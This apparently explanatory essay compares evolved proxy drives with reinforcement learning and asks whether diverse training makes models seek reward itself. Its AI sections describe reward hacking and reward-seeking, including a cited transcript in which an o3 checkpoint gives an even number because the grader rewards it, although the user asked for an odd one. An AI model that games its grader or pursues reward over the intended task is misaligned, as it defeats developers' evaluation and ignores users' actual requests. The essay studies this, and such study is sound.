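# Does environmental diversity turn proxy drives into pursuit of the true target? Evolution and reinforcement learning

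## What are proxy drives and true targets?

A proxy drive is a motivation toward something that was only correlated with what a selection process was scoring. The human taste for sugar is the usual example. Sugar contains calories, and sweetness is a chemical sign of them that an animal can detect in the first mouthful. Sweetness is also a sign of safety, because sweet things are rarely poisonous. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) gives this as the general explanation of why people like sweetness, and notes that in nature it comes mostly from fruit and honey. Babies' facial expressions suggest that they like it from birth. The taste doesn't depend on any thought of descendants, but on this account, ancestors who had it ate better and left more descendants, who inherited it.

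Natural selection favored animals that left more descendants, but the animals evolved proxy drives rather than a desire for descendants, perhaps because ancestral environments were stable. Where sweet food reliably provided calories, an animal that liked sweetness did about as well as one that somehow pursued descendants as such. Developers now train AI systems by a process that resembles natural selection in some respects, but they use a great many different tasks. If stability preserved the proxies, then training on tasks that have little in common except a reward might produce a system with a general disposition to seek reward.

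### Fitness and ancestral environments

In *Be fruitful and multiply*, the philosopher of biology Rick Morris (2019) uses a standard definition of fitness: an organism's propensity to leave offspring in the next generation in a particular environment. A fast deer is fitter than a slow one where wolves hunt, but may have no advantage where there are no wolves. Inclusive fitness covers an organism's whole genetic contribution to later generations, both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives. Sisters share, on average, half of the genetic variants that differ between people, so a woman who enables her sister to raise two additional children contributes about as much as if she had raised one more herself. Inclusive fitness is the true target of natural selection, meaning the quantity on which it actually selects.

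A proxy's cue validity is how well it predicts the true target in a given environment. Sweetness predicts descendants through two links, from taste to calories and from calories to descendants, and modern food has weakened both. Calorie-free sweeteners break the link between taste and calories, which *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* (2025) describes as a form of nutritional decoupling. Cheap refined sugar still supplies calories but weakens the second link, since extra calories do little for the survival of someone who already has plenty. Sweetness can also fail as a sign that something is safe to eat. Antifreeze is sweet and poisonous, and Reed and McDaniel report that it causes a large share of fatal accidental poisonings in dogs.

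*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) points out that the urge to eat ripe fruit immediately was once useful, because the fruit would soon spoil or others might eat it. The same urge leads to overeating when sweets are always available. In Britain, only 9% of children and 19% of adults keep to the recommended intake of free sugars, according to figures in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025).

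The sugar case should be treated with caution because tooth decay and diabetes harm health, while natural selection favors inclusive fitness. Morris gives the example of a childless woman of thirty, an only child of only children, who has had her tubes tied. Her health may improve or decline for decades while her inclusive fitness stays near zero. The modern sweet tooth clearly no longer tracks nutrition, but it is much less clear that it leaves people with fewer descendants. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* also argues that past scarcity is not a sufficient explanation of unhealthy eating.

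An ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which selection favored a trait, and it may differ from trait to trait. Writers on human evolution often mean the African savanna, but people's need for vitamin C in their food is older, as Morris explains. Most mammals make the vitamin themselves. The branch of primates that includes monkeys and apes split from the lemurs' branch about 50 million years ago and lost this ability, presumably because its early members ate so much fruit that they did not need it. As a result, sailors on long voyages without fruit got scurvy.

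### Organisms as executors of adaptations

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) is the classic statement of the gap between what evolution selects for and what organisms want. Yudkowsky argues that selection within a species favors only inclusive fitness, yet no human had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. People instead have "a thousand shards of desire", such as desires for sugar and fat, sex, status, their children, and music. They keep pursuing these even when the link to reproduction is gone, as when they have sex using contraception.

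Yudkowsky explains this in two stages. Before any animal could reason about distant consequences, evolution produced brains with internal reward signals, each triggered by an immediate result of the animal's behavior that correlated with later reproduction. Apples tasted good, for example, so an animal only had to learn where to find them. It didn't need to know that eating them would store fat, which would help it survive the winter and have offspring the next summer. When human ancestors later became capable of general planning, they used it to get more of what already felt rewarding. A companion essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which takes its title from a formulation by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, distinguishes the cause of a taste bud from its consequences. People have taste buds for sugar because many generations of ancestors who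 liked sugar reproduced. Liking sugar may now reduce reproduction, but the taste bud does not change in response.

*Thou Art Godshatter* does not rule out animals that pursue fitness directly. A creature that cared only about inclusive fitness, and knew that starvation prevents reproduction, would eat without needing to feel hungry. The essay attributes the absence of such creatures to evolution's inability to completely redesign a brain and to the limits of early nervous systems. It does not cite stable environments as a cause, though readers sometimes conflate the two explanations.

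### Earning reward and seeking it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe how this works for language models. The model gets a task in an environment, which consists of the actions it can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. The model's policy is how it chooses actions, which for a language model means the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. Each complete attempt is called an episode. A grader, such as a test suite or another model with a marking scheme, gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

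One environment might be a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests. Another might imitate a spreadsheet program, where the task is to summarize revenue by region and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The variety is expensive. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in the following year.

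Nothing in this sequence requires the model to know that reward exists. The number goes to the algorithm that changes the weights, and it changes them whether or not the model has any representation of being scored. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical post that proposes the AI half of the hypothesis, gives the limiting case: a model could simply memorize a table of good actions for every training environment and collect full reward without a thought about reward. (Some researchers go further and argue that reward is not what trained systems should generally be expected to pursue.)

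Reward-seeking is narrower than earning reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if it has some internal representation of its grader and its beliefs about what that grader will score highly shape its behavior. The model may pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Reward-seeking can also vary by degree and context, so a model might reason about graders when writing code but never in ordinary conversation. In one selected transcript from the paper, a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training, gives an even number.

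That transcript also shows the difference between reward and the intended goal, which is what the developers want the model to do. A grader measures the intended goal imperfectly. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task, for instance by looking up later versions of a software project in which someone has already fixed the bug. Reward is therefore a proxy for what the developers want, and Højmark and colleagues use "proxy" in that sense. But reward is the true target of the selection process, because training changes the weights according to reward, not the developers' intentions. "True" does not mean desirable here, and a model that came to pursue reward could be the kind its developers were trying to avoid.

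### How evolution corresponds to training

| Evolution | Reinforcement learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness; a training algorithm calculates which way to move the weights |
| Lifetime | Episode | Each organism lives once; one model makes a great many attempts, and all of them change the same weights |
| Inclusive fitness | Reward | Nobody assigns fitness; a grader that people built assigns reward |
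| Ancestral environments | Training environments | Developers choose the training environments and can redesign them |

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put the comparison on a mathematical footing. Starting from a general description of a training update, they derived the Price equation, which biologists use to follow the average level of a trait from one generation to the next. The "population" in their version consists of the attempts a single model might make; there are no rival models. Give each possible attempt a score s for some trait, say 1 if it copies a hint from the user and 0 if it does not. Let T be the average of s, and let ω be the factor by which one update multiplies the probability of a given attempt. Then

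ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the update favors attempts that have the trait. The other term is the average change in the attempts' trait scores, weighted by ω. It is zero for any trait an observer can see in the output, because the update doesn't change whether a given output copies the hint. If half of all attempts copy the hint, and an update makes those 1.2 times as probable and the rest 0.8 times as probable, the covariance is 0.1 and the share of attempts that copy the hint rises from 50% to 60%.

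Reward enters this formula only through ω. A trait can therefore spread because it tends to appear in high-scoring attempts, even if it did nothing to earn the score. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They rewarded only a hidden quality of the actions. A trait that correlated positively with this quality rose, and one that correlated negatively fell. The equation also closely accounted for changes in a small language model's tendency to follow users' wrong hints as it trained on arithmetic. The sweet tooth arose by the same mechanism, although copying hints is a pattern in outputs, whereas a drive is a supposed cause of such patterns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since introduced another formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training.

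The simulation also confirms that a selection process cannot spread a trait that no attempt displays, however well the trait would score. Evolution and language model training may differ a lot in this respect. If no human before the twentieth century had a concept of inclusive fitness, selection could not favor people who explicitly pursued it. A language model, by contrast, has usually read about graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins.

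Animals also learn within their lifetimes from internal reward signals, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste, so one could compare the reward in AI training to those signals rather than to fitness. The human counterpart of a reward-seeking model would then be someone who chases pleasure, and such people are fairly common. The hypothesis compares reward to fitness, and its evolutionary half makes sense only with that comparison.

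### The hypothesis in three claims

1. Proxy drives lasted because the environments in which they evolved were stable.
2. Enough variation between environments makes every proxy fail somewhere.
3. What then replaces the proxies is pursuit of the true target, and not something else.

The claim about stability is historical, and it would be false if the drives persisted for some other reason. One possible reason, given by Lionel Page (2026) in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, is that working out the reproductive consequences of every possible action would be too demanding for any nervous system.

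For the claim about variation, environmental diversity means both the number of environments and how much they differ in which proxies work. Adding tasks can increase the number without adding much to the difference. For example, a thousand programming tasks may differ in language, length and subject while a single proxy, "make the tests pass", works in all of them.

Even if every proxy fails in some environment, a model might learn something other than reward-seeking. It could acquire a gated bundle, a set of local proxies that are each active only in the environments where they work, much as a dog might keep its sweet tooth but learn to avoid sweet-tasting antifreeze. It could pursue the intended goal, which earns full reward wherever the grader is accurate. Højmark and colleagues stress that such a model can behave identically to a reward-seeker throughout training. Or it could pursue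 something else closely related to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do as well as possible under selection, and gives no particular reason to expect it over the others.

The evolutionary half of the hypothesis supports the AI half less than it may seem to. If stable environments did preserve the human taste for sugar, that would show that proxies can last in stable environments, but they might also last, in some more elaborate form, in unstable ones. Conversely, varied training could produce reward-seekers even if the taste for sugar survived for reasons unrelated to stability.

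## When does selection favor a proxy over the target itself?

An animal could in principle pursue descendants directly, so a proxy drive's correlation with fitness is not enough to explain why selection favored it. Most of the formal explanations come from economists who wanted to explain the origin of preferences, which their models usually take as given. Their answers depend on how an animal's own information compares with the information selection has built into it.

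### Tastes as corrections for ignorance

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model an animal that decides once whether to take an opportunity, such as eating food near a jealous rival. The animal succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which has probability p if it takes the opportunity and q if it doesn't. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the animal has only a noisy signal of each, which it converts into an estimate. The key restriction is that it must use the same conversion rule for every signal, however reliable the signal is.

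Selection can adjust how much the animal values success, which the model sets at 1, and how much it values the act of eating, which the model calls y. The animal eats when

y + (its estimate of p − its estimate of q) > 0

If y is zero, the animal pursues the target alone and treats food purely as a means. If y is positive, it has a taste for food. Write δ for the animal's estimate of p − q, and assume that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true difference on average. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y then satisfies

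E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

An animal with taste y is undecided exactly when δ = −y. The equation therefore requires that, on average, eating makes no difference to success in those cases. If an animal judges borderline cases correctly, it does best with no taste for food; otherwise, some built-in liking or dislike improves its decisions.

In one of their examples, the animal reads p perfectly, and p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The chance of success without food, q, is always one in three, but the animal's signal of q is pure noise that averages one in two. The animal therefore passes up too many meals. The best correction is a taste for food worth a third as much as success, which raises the animal's chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An animal that knew q would succeed about 55.6% of the time without any taste for food.

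The strength of an animal's taste for something thus depends on both the thing's value and the animal's mistakes about it. People need no separate urge toward courtship if they like sex and know which behavior leads to it. By contrast, the urge to blink becomes irresistible within seconds, presumably because people almost never have reliable information that blinking would be a bad idea.

A taste for a food is much easier to evolve than an understanding of why the food is beneficial. If some ancestors liked carrots slightly more than others did, selection could favor them however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require trial and error over a vastly larger set of possible changes to the brain. Direct pursuit of inclusive fitness would be harder still, because the animal would need to estimate its effects on its relatives'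 reproduction as well as its own. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, Jonathan Birch (2019) stresses that complex adaptations accumulate through small improvements. A taste can evolve this way more easily than a theory of reproduction can.

If the odds p and q never changed, selection could simply attach a reward to whichever action was right. Samuelson and Swinkels are more interested in environments that are stable in some respects and unstable in others. Suppose that the migration routes of game shifted quickly by evolutionary standards, in ways a hunter could observe, while the risk of famine stayed roughly constant. A hunter who concludes that today's hunt is too dangerous is then quite likely to be right. A hunter who concludes that food is now so plentiful that a steak within reach isn't worth eating is probably wrong, since famine may come next year even after many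 good ones. Selection should therefore favor hunters who rely on their beliefs when deciding whether to hunt, but on their appetite when deciding whether to eat.

Another of their examples compares two situations in which eating has the same average chance of success, 9/16, and the animal can see the true chance on each occasion. In one, the chance ranges from 3/8 to 3/4, and the best built-in push toward eating is 3/8. In the other, it ranges from 1/8 to 1, and the best push is 1/8. The proxy weakens as the environment becomes more variable, provided the animal can observe the variation. This is the closest result in the model to the claim that stable environments preserve proxies, but it isn't a general law, because they also construct a case in which the best push is zero where the animal's information is relatively poor and nonzero where it is better.

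### Novelty and flexible preferences

Selection could also fix an animal's behavior directly, without giving it preferences. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) argues that novelty makes this a bad solution. His model is a two-armed bandit, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Each try yields some rate of consumption, and a fixed biological function determines the expected rate of offspring at that rate of consumption.

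An animal with a hard-wired preference for the left-hand option does well only if that option is better. Robson's flexible individual instead feels a satisfaction that matches the biological function and uses it in a rule of thumb. It alternates between the options, keeps a running total of the difference in satisfaction, and commits to the one that is ahead once the difference passes a preset threshold. With enough repetitions, it adapts optimally to any pair of payoff distributions, without needing beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that is optimal for every pair of distributions must choose as though it were using this same utility function.

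Real animals can come close to such performance. Robson's survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) describes a 1978 experiment in which great tits faced a two-armed bandit with unknown chances of food. The birds gave up some immediate food to gain information and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum.

The flexible individual still pursues a proxy, because it seeks satisfaction from consumption and does not consider offspring. Robson attributes this to one lifetime producing too few offspring to learn from. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example in which option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual who tries each once, commits to whichever produced more, and flips a coin after a tie will choose B a third of the time. An individual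 born with a liking for A never makes this mistake, because its liking reflects the experience of many ancestors. The option it settles on yields 5/3 offspring on average, compared with 14/9 for the individual that experiments.

Robson and Robalino use a foraging problem to separate the behavior that selection should fix from the behavior it should leave open. An individual must choose which foods to look for and where to look for each. If the whole problem has stayed the same for a long time, selection can prescribe both the foods and the places. If the chance of finding each food changes too quickly for selection to follow, it is better to build in a utility function over foods and let the individual, who can observe local conditions, decide where to go and how to divide the time. Selection therefore favors flexible pursuit of ends when the means are novel. But the ends in this model are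 still foods, and their effect on offspring must hold steady for the utility function to work.

The philosopher Jack Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, doubts that these models explain the origin of preferences. He thinks the bandit problem represents complexity rather than novelty, because no new options appear in it. The rule of thumb also requires an animal to remember a running total, possibly for a long time, and assumes that the animal can already feel the satisfactions whose evolution the models are meant to explain. Robson also doesn't show that human ancestors ever competed with rigid automata. These objections weaken the models as accounts of how preferences evolved, but they matter less for the comparison between consumption and offspring as sources of feedback, which depends only on how rarely offspring arrive.

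### Change within and between generations

In *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991), the biologist David Stephens distinguished change between generations from change within a single lifetime. Learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay fairly regular within each lifetime. If nothing changes between generations, selection can fix the right behavior, so the animal doesn't need to learn it. If conditions change from day to day without any pattern, what the animal learned yesterday is useless today.

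A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects proxies. Suppose a fixed proxy's score equals its cue validity, so a sweet tooth scores 0.95 in a generation where sweetness has a validity of 0.95. An animal that pursues descendants directly judges its situation well enough to score 0.85, but it loses 0.10 to the demands of judging, such as the energy a large brain consumes and the long childhood it requires. This leaves 0.75. Another animal relearns which cues work in its own generation and scores 0.80.

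At a constant validity of 0.95 the fixed proxy wins easily. It would win even if pursuing the target cost nothing, because an animal that judges for itself makes more mistakes than one with a nearly perfect instinct. Now let generations alternate between a validity of 0.95 and one of 0.35. The ordinary average is 0.65, but numbers of descendants multiply from one generation to the next, so the relevant average is the geometric mean:

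√(0.95 × 0.35) ≈ 0.58

The fixed proxy now does worse than both alternatives, and relearning does better than pursuing the target, 0.80 to 0.75. If the lineages start at equal size, the relearning lineage is about 26 times as large as the fixed-proxy lineage after ten generations.

| Conditions | Fixed proxy | Relearning | Pursuit of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity always 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.80 | 0.75 |
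| Validity 0.35 in one generation out of ten | **0.86** | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Validity 0.35 in one generation out of five | 0.78 | **0.80** | 0.75 |
| Validity 0.35 in every other generation | 0.58 | **0.80** | 0.75 |
| The same, but pursuit costs only 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 | **0.82** |
| The same, but relearning earns only 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | **0.75** |

Selection can favor a proxy even if its validity varies a fair amount across generations. With these payoffs, sweetness would have to fail in more than about 17% of generations before relearning did better than the sweet tooth. How badly sweetness fails also matters. If validity alternated between 0.95 and 0.75, the sweet tooth would average 0.84 and still do better than relearning.

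Selection favors pursuing the target only if the proxy fails badly and relearning is also a poor substitute. That could happen if the penalty for pursuing the target falls below 0.05 in this example, or if relearning becomes less effective, for instance when cues change several times within a lifetime, as in Stephens's case of an irregular life. The last row of the table assumes, in favor of pursuing the target, that rapid change doesn't impair the animal's judgment about descendants.

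Learning also requires surviving one's mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is one reason people fear snakes but not mushrooms. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp brings a fatal bite one time in a thousand and otherwise has no effect, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in a thousand and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but almost everyone who tries it learns to stop. People crossing the swamp get no warning before the fatal bite. A fixed fear is therefore more useful against snakes, even if many swamps are safe.

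The geometric mean applies because everybody in a generation shares the same luck. Robson and Robalino explain that a population grows more slowly in the long run when its members share risks than when they face the same risks independently, though they note that this difference can disappear in models where births and deaths happen continuously instead of in distinct generations. In the example, suppose validity is 0.35 for one-fifth of the individuals in every generation, perhaps because they live in a different valley. The fixed proxy then gets the ordinary average, 0.83, and beats relearning. If validity instead falls to 0.35 for everybody in one generation out of five, the proxy gets the geometric mean, 0.78, and loses. Proxies therefore do better when conditions vary across places than when they vary across time. Training on a mixture of tasks at every step looks more like variation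 across places.

The example doesn't explain how the relearning animal discovers that a cue has failed. It can't wait to see how many grandchildren it has, for the reason Robson gives. It might notice that something sweet didn't relieve its hunger, but then it is using relief of hunger as a proxy, and its learning depends on that proxy staying reliable. Relearning therefore replaces a fixed drive toward the cue with a more basic fixed drive.

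### Searching for the best built-in reward

Computer simulations can test which drives would serve a learning animal best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines an optimal reward function as the internal reward that gives a particular learning agent the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments. The agent tries to maximize its internal reward, but the experimenters separately score its whole life for fitness, so behavior that earns more reward may not increase fitness.

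Their main demonstration uses a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ between environments. The agent gains one unit of fitness for each time step it isn't hungry, and a meal satisfies it for only one step. Water doesn't directly add fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. To gain much fitness, the agent must keep traveling between the two corners.

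The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that gradually estimates how much future reward will follow each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each lifetime lasted 75,000 steps. For every reward function, they tried a range of learning and exploration rates and kept the best result.

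The winning reward function had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus received slightly less reward, by 0.04, when it was also thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on its fitness. Many reward functions outperformed the best one based on hunger alone, and all of them penalized thirst in a hungry agent. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Other reward functions made relief from thirst too attractive, so the agent was free of thirst for much more of its life but achieved lower fitness.

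Rewarding fitness itself fails here because the agent has limited time to learn. In principle, Q-learning converges on the best behavior for whatever reward it receives, so an agent with unlimited time should eventually discover that drinking makes eating possible. But in a finite lifetime, a young agent rewarded only for satisfied hunger gets no signal that finding water was progress. A small penalty for thirst provides that signal immediately. The most literal fitness reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because it lacked small negative rewards, which encourage exploration by making actions the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones.

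The result depends on which features varied. The locations of food and water changed between environments, so the agent had to learn them each time, but the need for water was constant, and the best reward function included it. Singh and colleagues propose that, in general, built-in rewards capture what is constant across environments and learning within a lifetime captures the rest. Diversity in this simulation favored a proxy that held in all the environments, combined with learning about everything that varied, over a reward for fitness alone. But the experiment included no environments in which thirst stopped mattering, so it can't show what would replace a proxy that fails. The experimenters also found the best reward by searching exhaustively through the possible ones, which doesn't show that natural selection would reach it.

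*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), extends the simulations to agents that learn a model of their surroundings and to worlds in which the latest observation doesn't reveal everything relevant. It also applies the same reasoning to curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. A learned association with food would also fade if exploring stopped leading to food, but the urge to explore doesn't. Singh and colleagues conclude that selection made curiosity a drive in its own right because exploring contributed to reproduction. If so, even the ability to adapt to a changing environment relies partly on a fixed proxy, a liking for whatever is new.

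### How much stability a proxy needs

The models so far treat pursuit of the target and pursuit of a proxy as alternatives, but an animal could combine them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, work out the best mixture. An individual chooses an action x, such as how much fat to store before winter. The ideal amount, σ, depends on conditions that nobody observes directly, and fitness y falls with the square of the error, so y = −(x − σ)². There are two independent clues to σ. One is s, the evidence of the evolutionary past, which has shaped the individual's preferences but which the individual doesn't know. The other is t, the individual's own observation of local conditions. The best utility function in this case is

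U = y − [λ / (1 − λ)] (x − s)²

λ is the precision of the ancestral evidence as a share of the combined precision of that evidence and the individual's own observations. The y term is pursuit of the target, fitness. The other term is a proxy, a plain liking for the amount that used to be best. Suppose the ancestral evidence points to 10 kilograms of fat and the individual's observations point to 5. If the ancestral evidence is four times as precise, λ is 0.8, the proxy gets four times the weight of fitness, and the individual stores 9 kilograms. If the individual's observations are four times as precise, the proxy gets a quarter of the weight of fitness and the individual stores 6 kilograms. As the ancestral evidence becomes uninformative, the proxy disappears and only the desire for fitness remains.

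This limiting case gives the hypothesis about stability its best theoretical support. Unstable environments make the past a poor guide, which in this model brings the utility function closer to pure fitness. But Rayo and Robson allow utility to depend on fitness from the start. They ask how much weight an individual should give to fitness if it can already care about fitness, and they don't model how that ability would evolve. If no ancestor had a concept of inclusive fitness, selection could reduce the weight on a failing proxy without putting any on the target. Relearning or a different proxy would then have to guide behavior instead.

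Instability is only one of two things that would weaken a proxy in the model. Because λ compares two sources of information, it falls when the ancestral evidence gets worse and also when the individual's own knowledge gets better. Claim 1, that proxy drives lasted because ancestral environments were stable, covers only the ancestral evidence. People who knew almost nothing about nutrition could have done best with strong tastes even in a fairly changeable world, since an unreliable taste may still be better than a guess. A well-informed animal could manage with weak tastes even if its world were stable.

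Claim 1 also doesn't require environments to have been stable overall. Hunting grounds, predators and the locations of food could all change, as long as food kept helping animals produce offspring. The theory supports a narrower version of the claim, that a proxy drive lasts where its link to fitness has long been reliable and individuals judge that link poorly. If this is right, appetites for things whose value held steady, such as energy when famine was always possible, should be strong and hard to change by argument. Built-in preferences should be weak and easily changed by experience where the value of something kept shifting in ways an animal could detect.

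## Did animal and human drives persist because environments were stable?

If proxy drives lasted because environments were stable, a sudden change should leave animals pursuing their old proxies at the expense of reproduction. Biologists have found many cases of this. Lineages that evolved in changing environments should also rely less on fixed proxies, but there is less evidence for that, and it is more mixed.

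### Evolutionary traps

An evolutionary trap occurs when animals' surroundings suddenly change and a cue that used to be reliable leads them to make harmful choices. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* calls this an ecological trap when the harmful choice is of a habitat.

Aquatic insects provide one of the best-studied examples. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarized, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side, and many aquatic insects use this to find places to feed and breed. Shallow water is the main natural source of such light, according to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, so the cue was once highly reliable. Asphalt roads and glass buildings now reflect similar light and attract the insects. Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, describe this as the first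 model system for studying how evolutionary traps arise.

Night-swarming mayflies are attracted to both the lamps and the asphalt of a lit bridge. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes an experiment in which a fairly weak torch beam attracted mayflies even beneath the brighter bridge lamps. A row of small lamps above the river might therefore keep the swarm away from the road.

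The same cue can mislead a parasite. Nematomorph worms grow inside mantids but spend the next stage of their lives in water. Infected mantids are attracted to horizontally polarized light and jump into the water. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* reports that strong polarization reliably indicates water that lasts all year, where the worms won't dry out. In field experiments, infected mantids jumped into pools that reflected more strongly polarized light. They also walked more often on asphalt, which polarizes light about as strongly as permanent water, than on cement.

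Learning often fails to free animals from traps. As *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains, some mistakes are fatal the first time, and some choices come only once in a lifetime. In other cases the animal never sees the result. A female frog often leaves after laying her eggs, so if the pond dries out and the tadpoles die, she doesn't learn to choose a deeper one next time.

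Learning can even create a trap. Gannets and other seabirds learn to follow boats because the fish thrown overboard are easy meals. This food is poor and unsuitable for their chicks, but each meal rewards the parent. The birds have adapted to a new environment, but they judge success by food, which is itself a proxy.

These cases show that proxies can outlast the conditions that made them useful, but not that animals had proxies because their environments were stable. Animals that could never have evolved to pursue descendants directly under any conditions would fall into the same traps. Traps are also far from universal, since many animals respond well to new predators and foods the first time they encounter them.

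Human examples are weaker evidence because many concern health. Morris points out that near-sightedness may have little or no effect on how many descendants people have if they can get glasses, and that breast cancer often develops after a woman has finished having children. Both may result from modern conditions, but neither clearly shows a drive that now reduces fitness.

### How people recognize their siblings

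Inclusive fitness depends on how closely people are related, which nobody can observe directly. In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed that the brain estimates relatedness from cues. In their account, it uses this estimate both to regulate how much people help someone and to discourage sex with close relatives, which tends to produce less healthy children.

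They tested two cues on more than 600 people. One was seeing one's mother care for the sibling as a newborn, which is a very good sign of kinship but is available only to older siblings. The other was the number of years the siblings had lived together as children. Participants reported how much they helped a sibling, how disgusting they found the thought of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered sibling incest among other people.

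For people who hadn't seen their mother with the newborn sibling, more years together went with more help, more disgust and stronger moral disapproval. For people who had seen it, years together predicted none of these. Lieberman and colleagues also compared the cues in 128 pairs of an older and a younger sibling:

| Cue | Correlation with helping the younger sibling | After controlling for the other cue |
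|---|---|---|
| Saw mother caring for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Years of living together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Years together also predicted most of the responses better than people's beliefs about whether a sibling was genetically related did. They predicted help and sexual aversion even toward siblings whom participants believed to be adopted or step-siblings. A later study, *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, likewise found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

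The evidence is correlational, so another cue that closely tracks these two could be responsible. But a generally stable or religious home is an unlikely explanation, because among people who lacked the newborn cue, moral disapproval of incest rose with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling but not with a same-sex sibling.

Claim 1 fits this case well, since mothers have cared for newborns for as long as there have been mammals. But Lieberman and colleagues give a different reason why the cues must be built in. A child could not learn which local cues indicate kinship without already knowing who its relatives were. This would be true no matter how unstable the environment was.

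Birth order did vary in ancestral families. The newborn cue was available to older siblings but not to younger ones, and this apparently produced a second cue, which the brain uses when the better one is missing. This is much like a gated bundle, in which each proxy operates only where it works. This variation added a proxy but didn't lead people to care about genetic relatedness itself.

### Do variable histories prevent traps?

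*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* discusses the "multiple predator hypothesis", which holds that prey that evolved among many kinds of predators are more likely to flee correctly from a new one. Island animals that evolved without predators often ignore signs of danger. If the hypothesis is right, variety broadens a proxy, so that an animal fears a whole class of things.

Tebbich and Teschke (2014), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, compared woodpecker finches from two habitats in the Galápagos, a dry zone with a variable food supply and a cloud forest with a stable one. They measured the birds' reactions to novelty, ability to solve a problem, and how readily they learned when the experimenters reversed which choice earned a reward. The birds from the variable habitat were more flexible overall but no better at problem-solving. Greater flexibility could help a bird escape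 a trap, though they didn't test this.

The pattern of change seems to matter as well as the amount. *Plasticity is a locally adapted trait with consequences for ecological dynamics* describes an experiment in which mites were raised in constant, random or periodic conditions, and some were then moved to conditions they hadn't experienced. The number of young mites fluctuated 72% less in populations from periodic conditions than in those from constant ones, and 70% less than in those from random ones. Populations from random conditions therefore fluctuated almost as much as those from constant ones. Steady numbers don't necessarily mean that the mites made good choices, but the result agrees with a prediction in *Developmental plasticity* that organisms can evolve flexible responses only to conditions they meet repeatedly. Their responses to wholly new conditions may do more harm than good.

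*Historical exposure to chemicals reduces tolerance to novel chemical stress in Daphnia* reports that water flea strains with a history of chemical pollution tolerated an unfamiliar chemical less well, and died more often, than strains without that history. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Adapting to past stresses can have drawbacks that appear only under a different stress.

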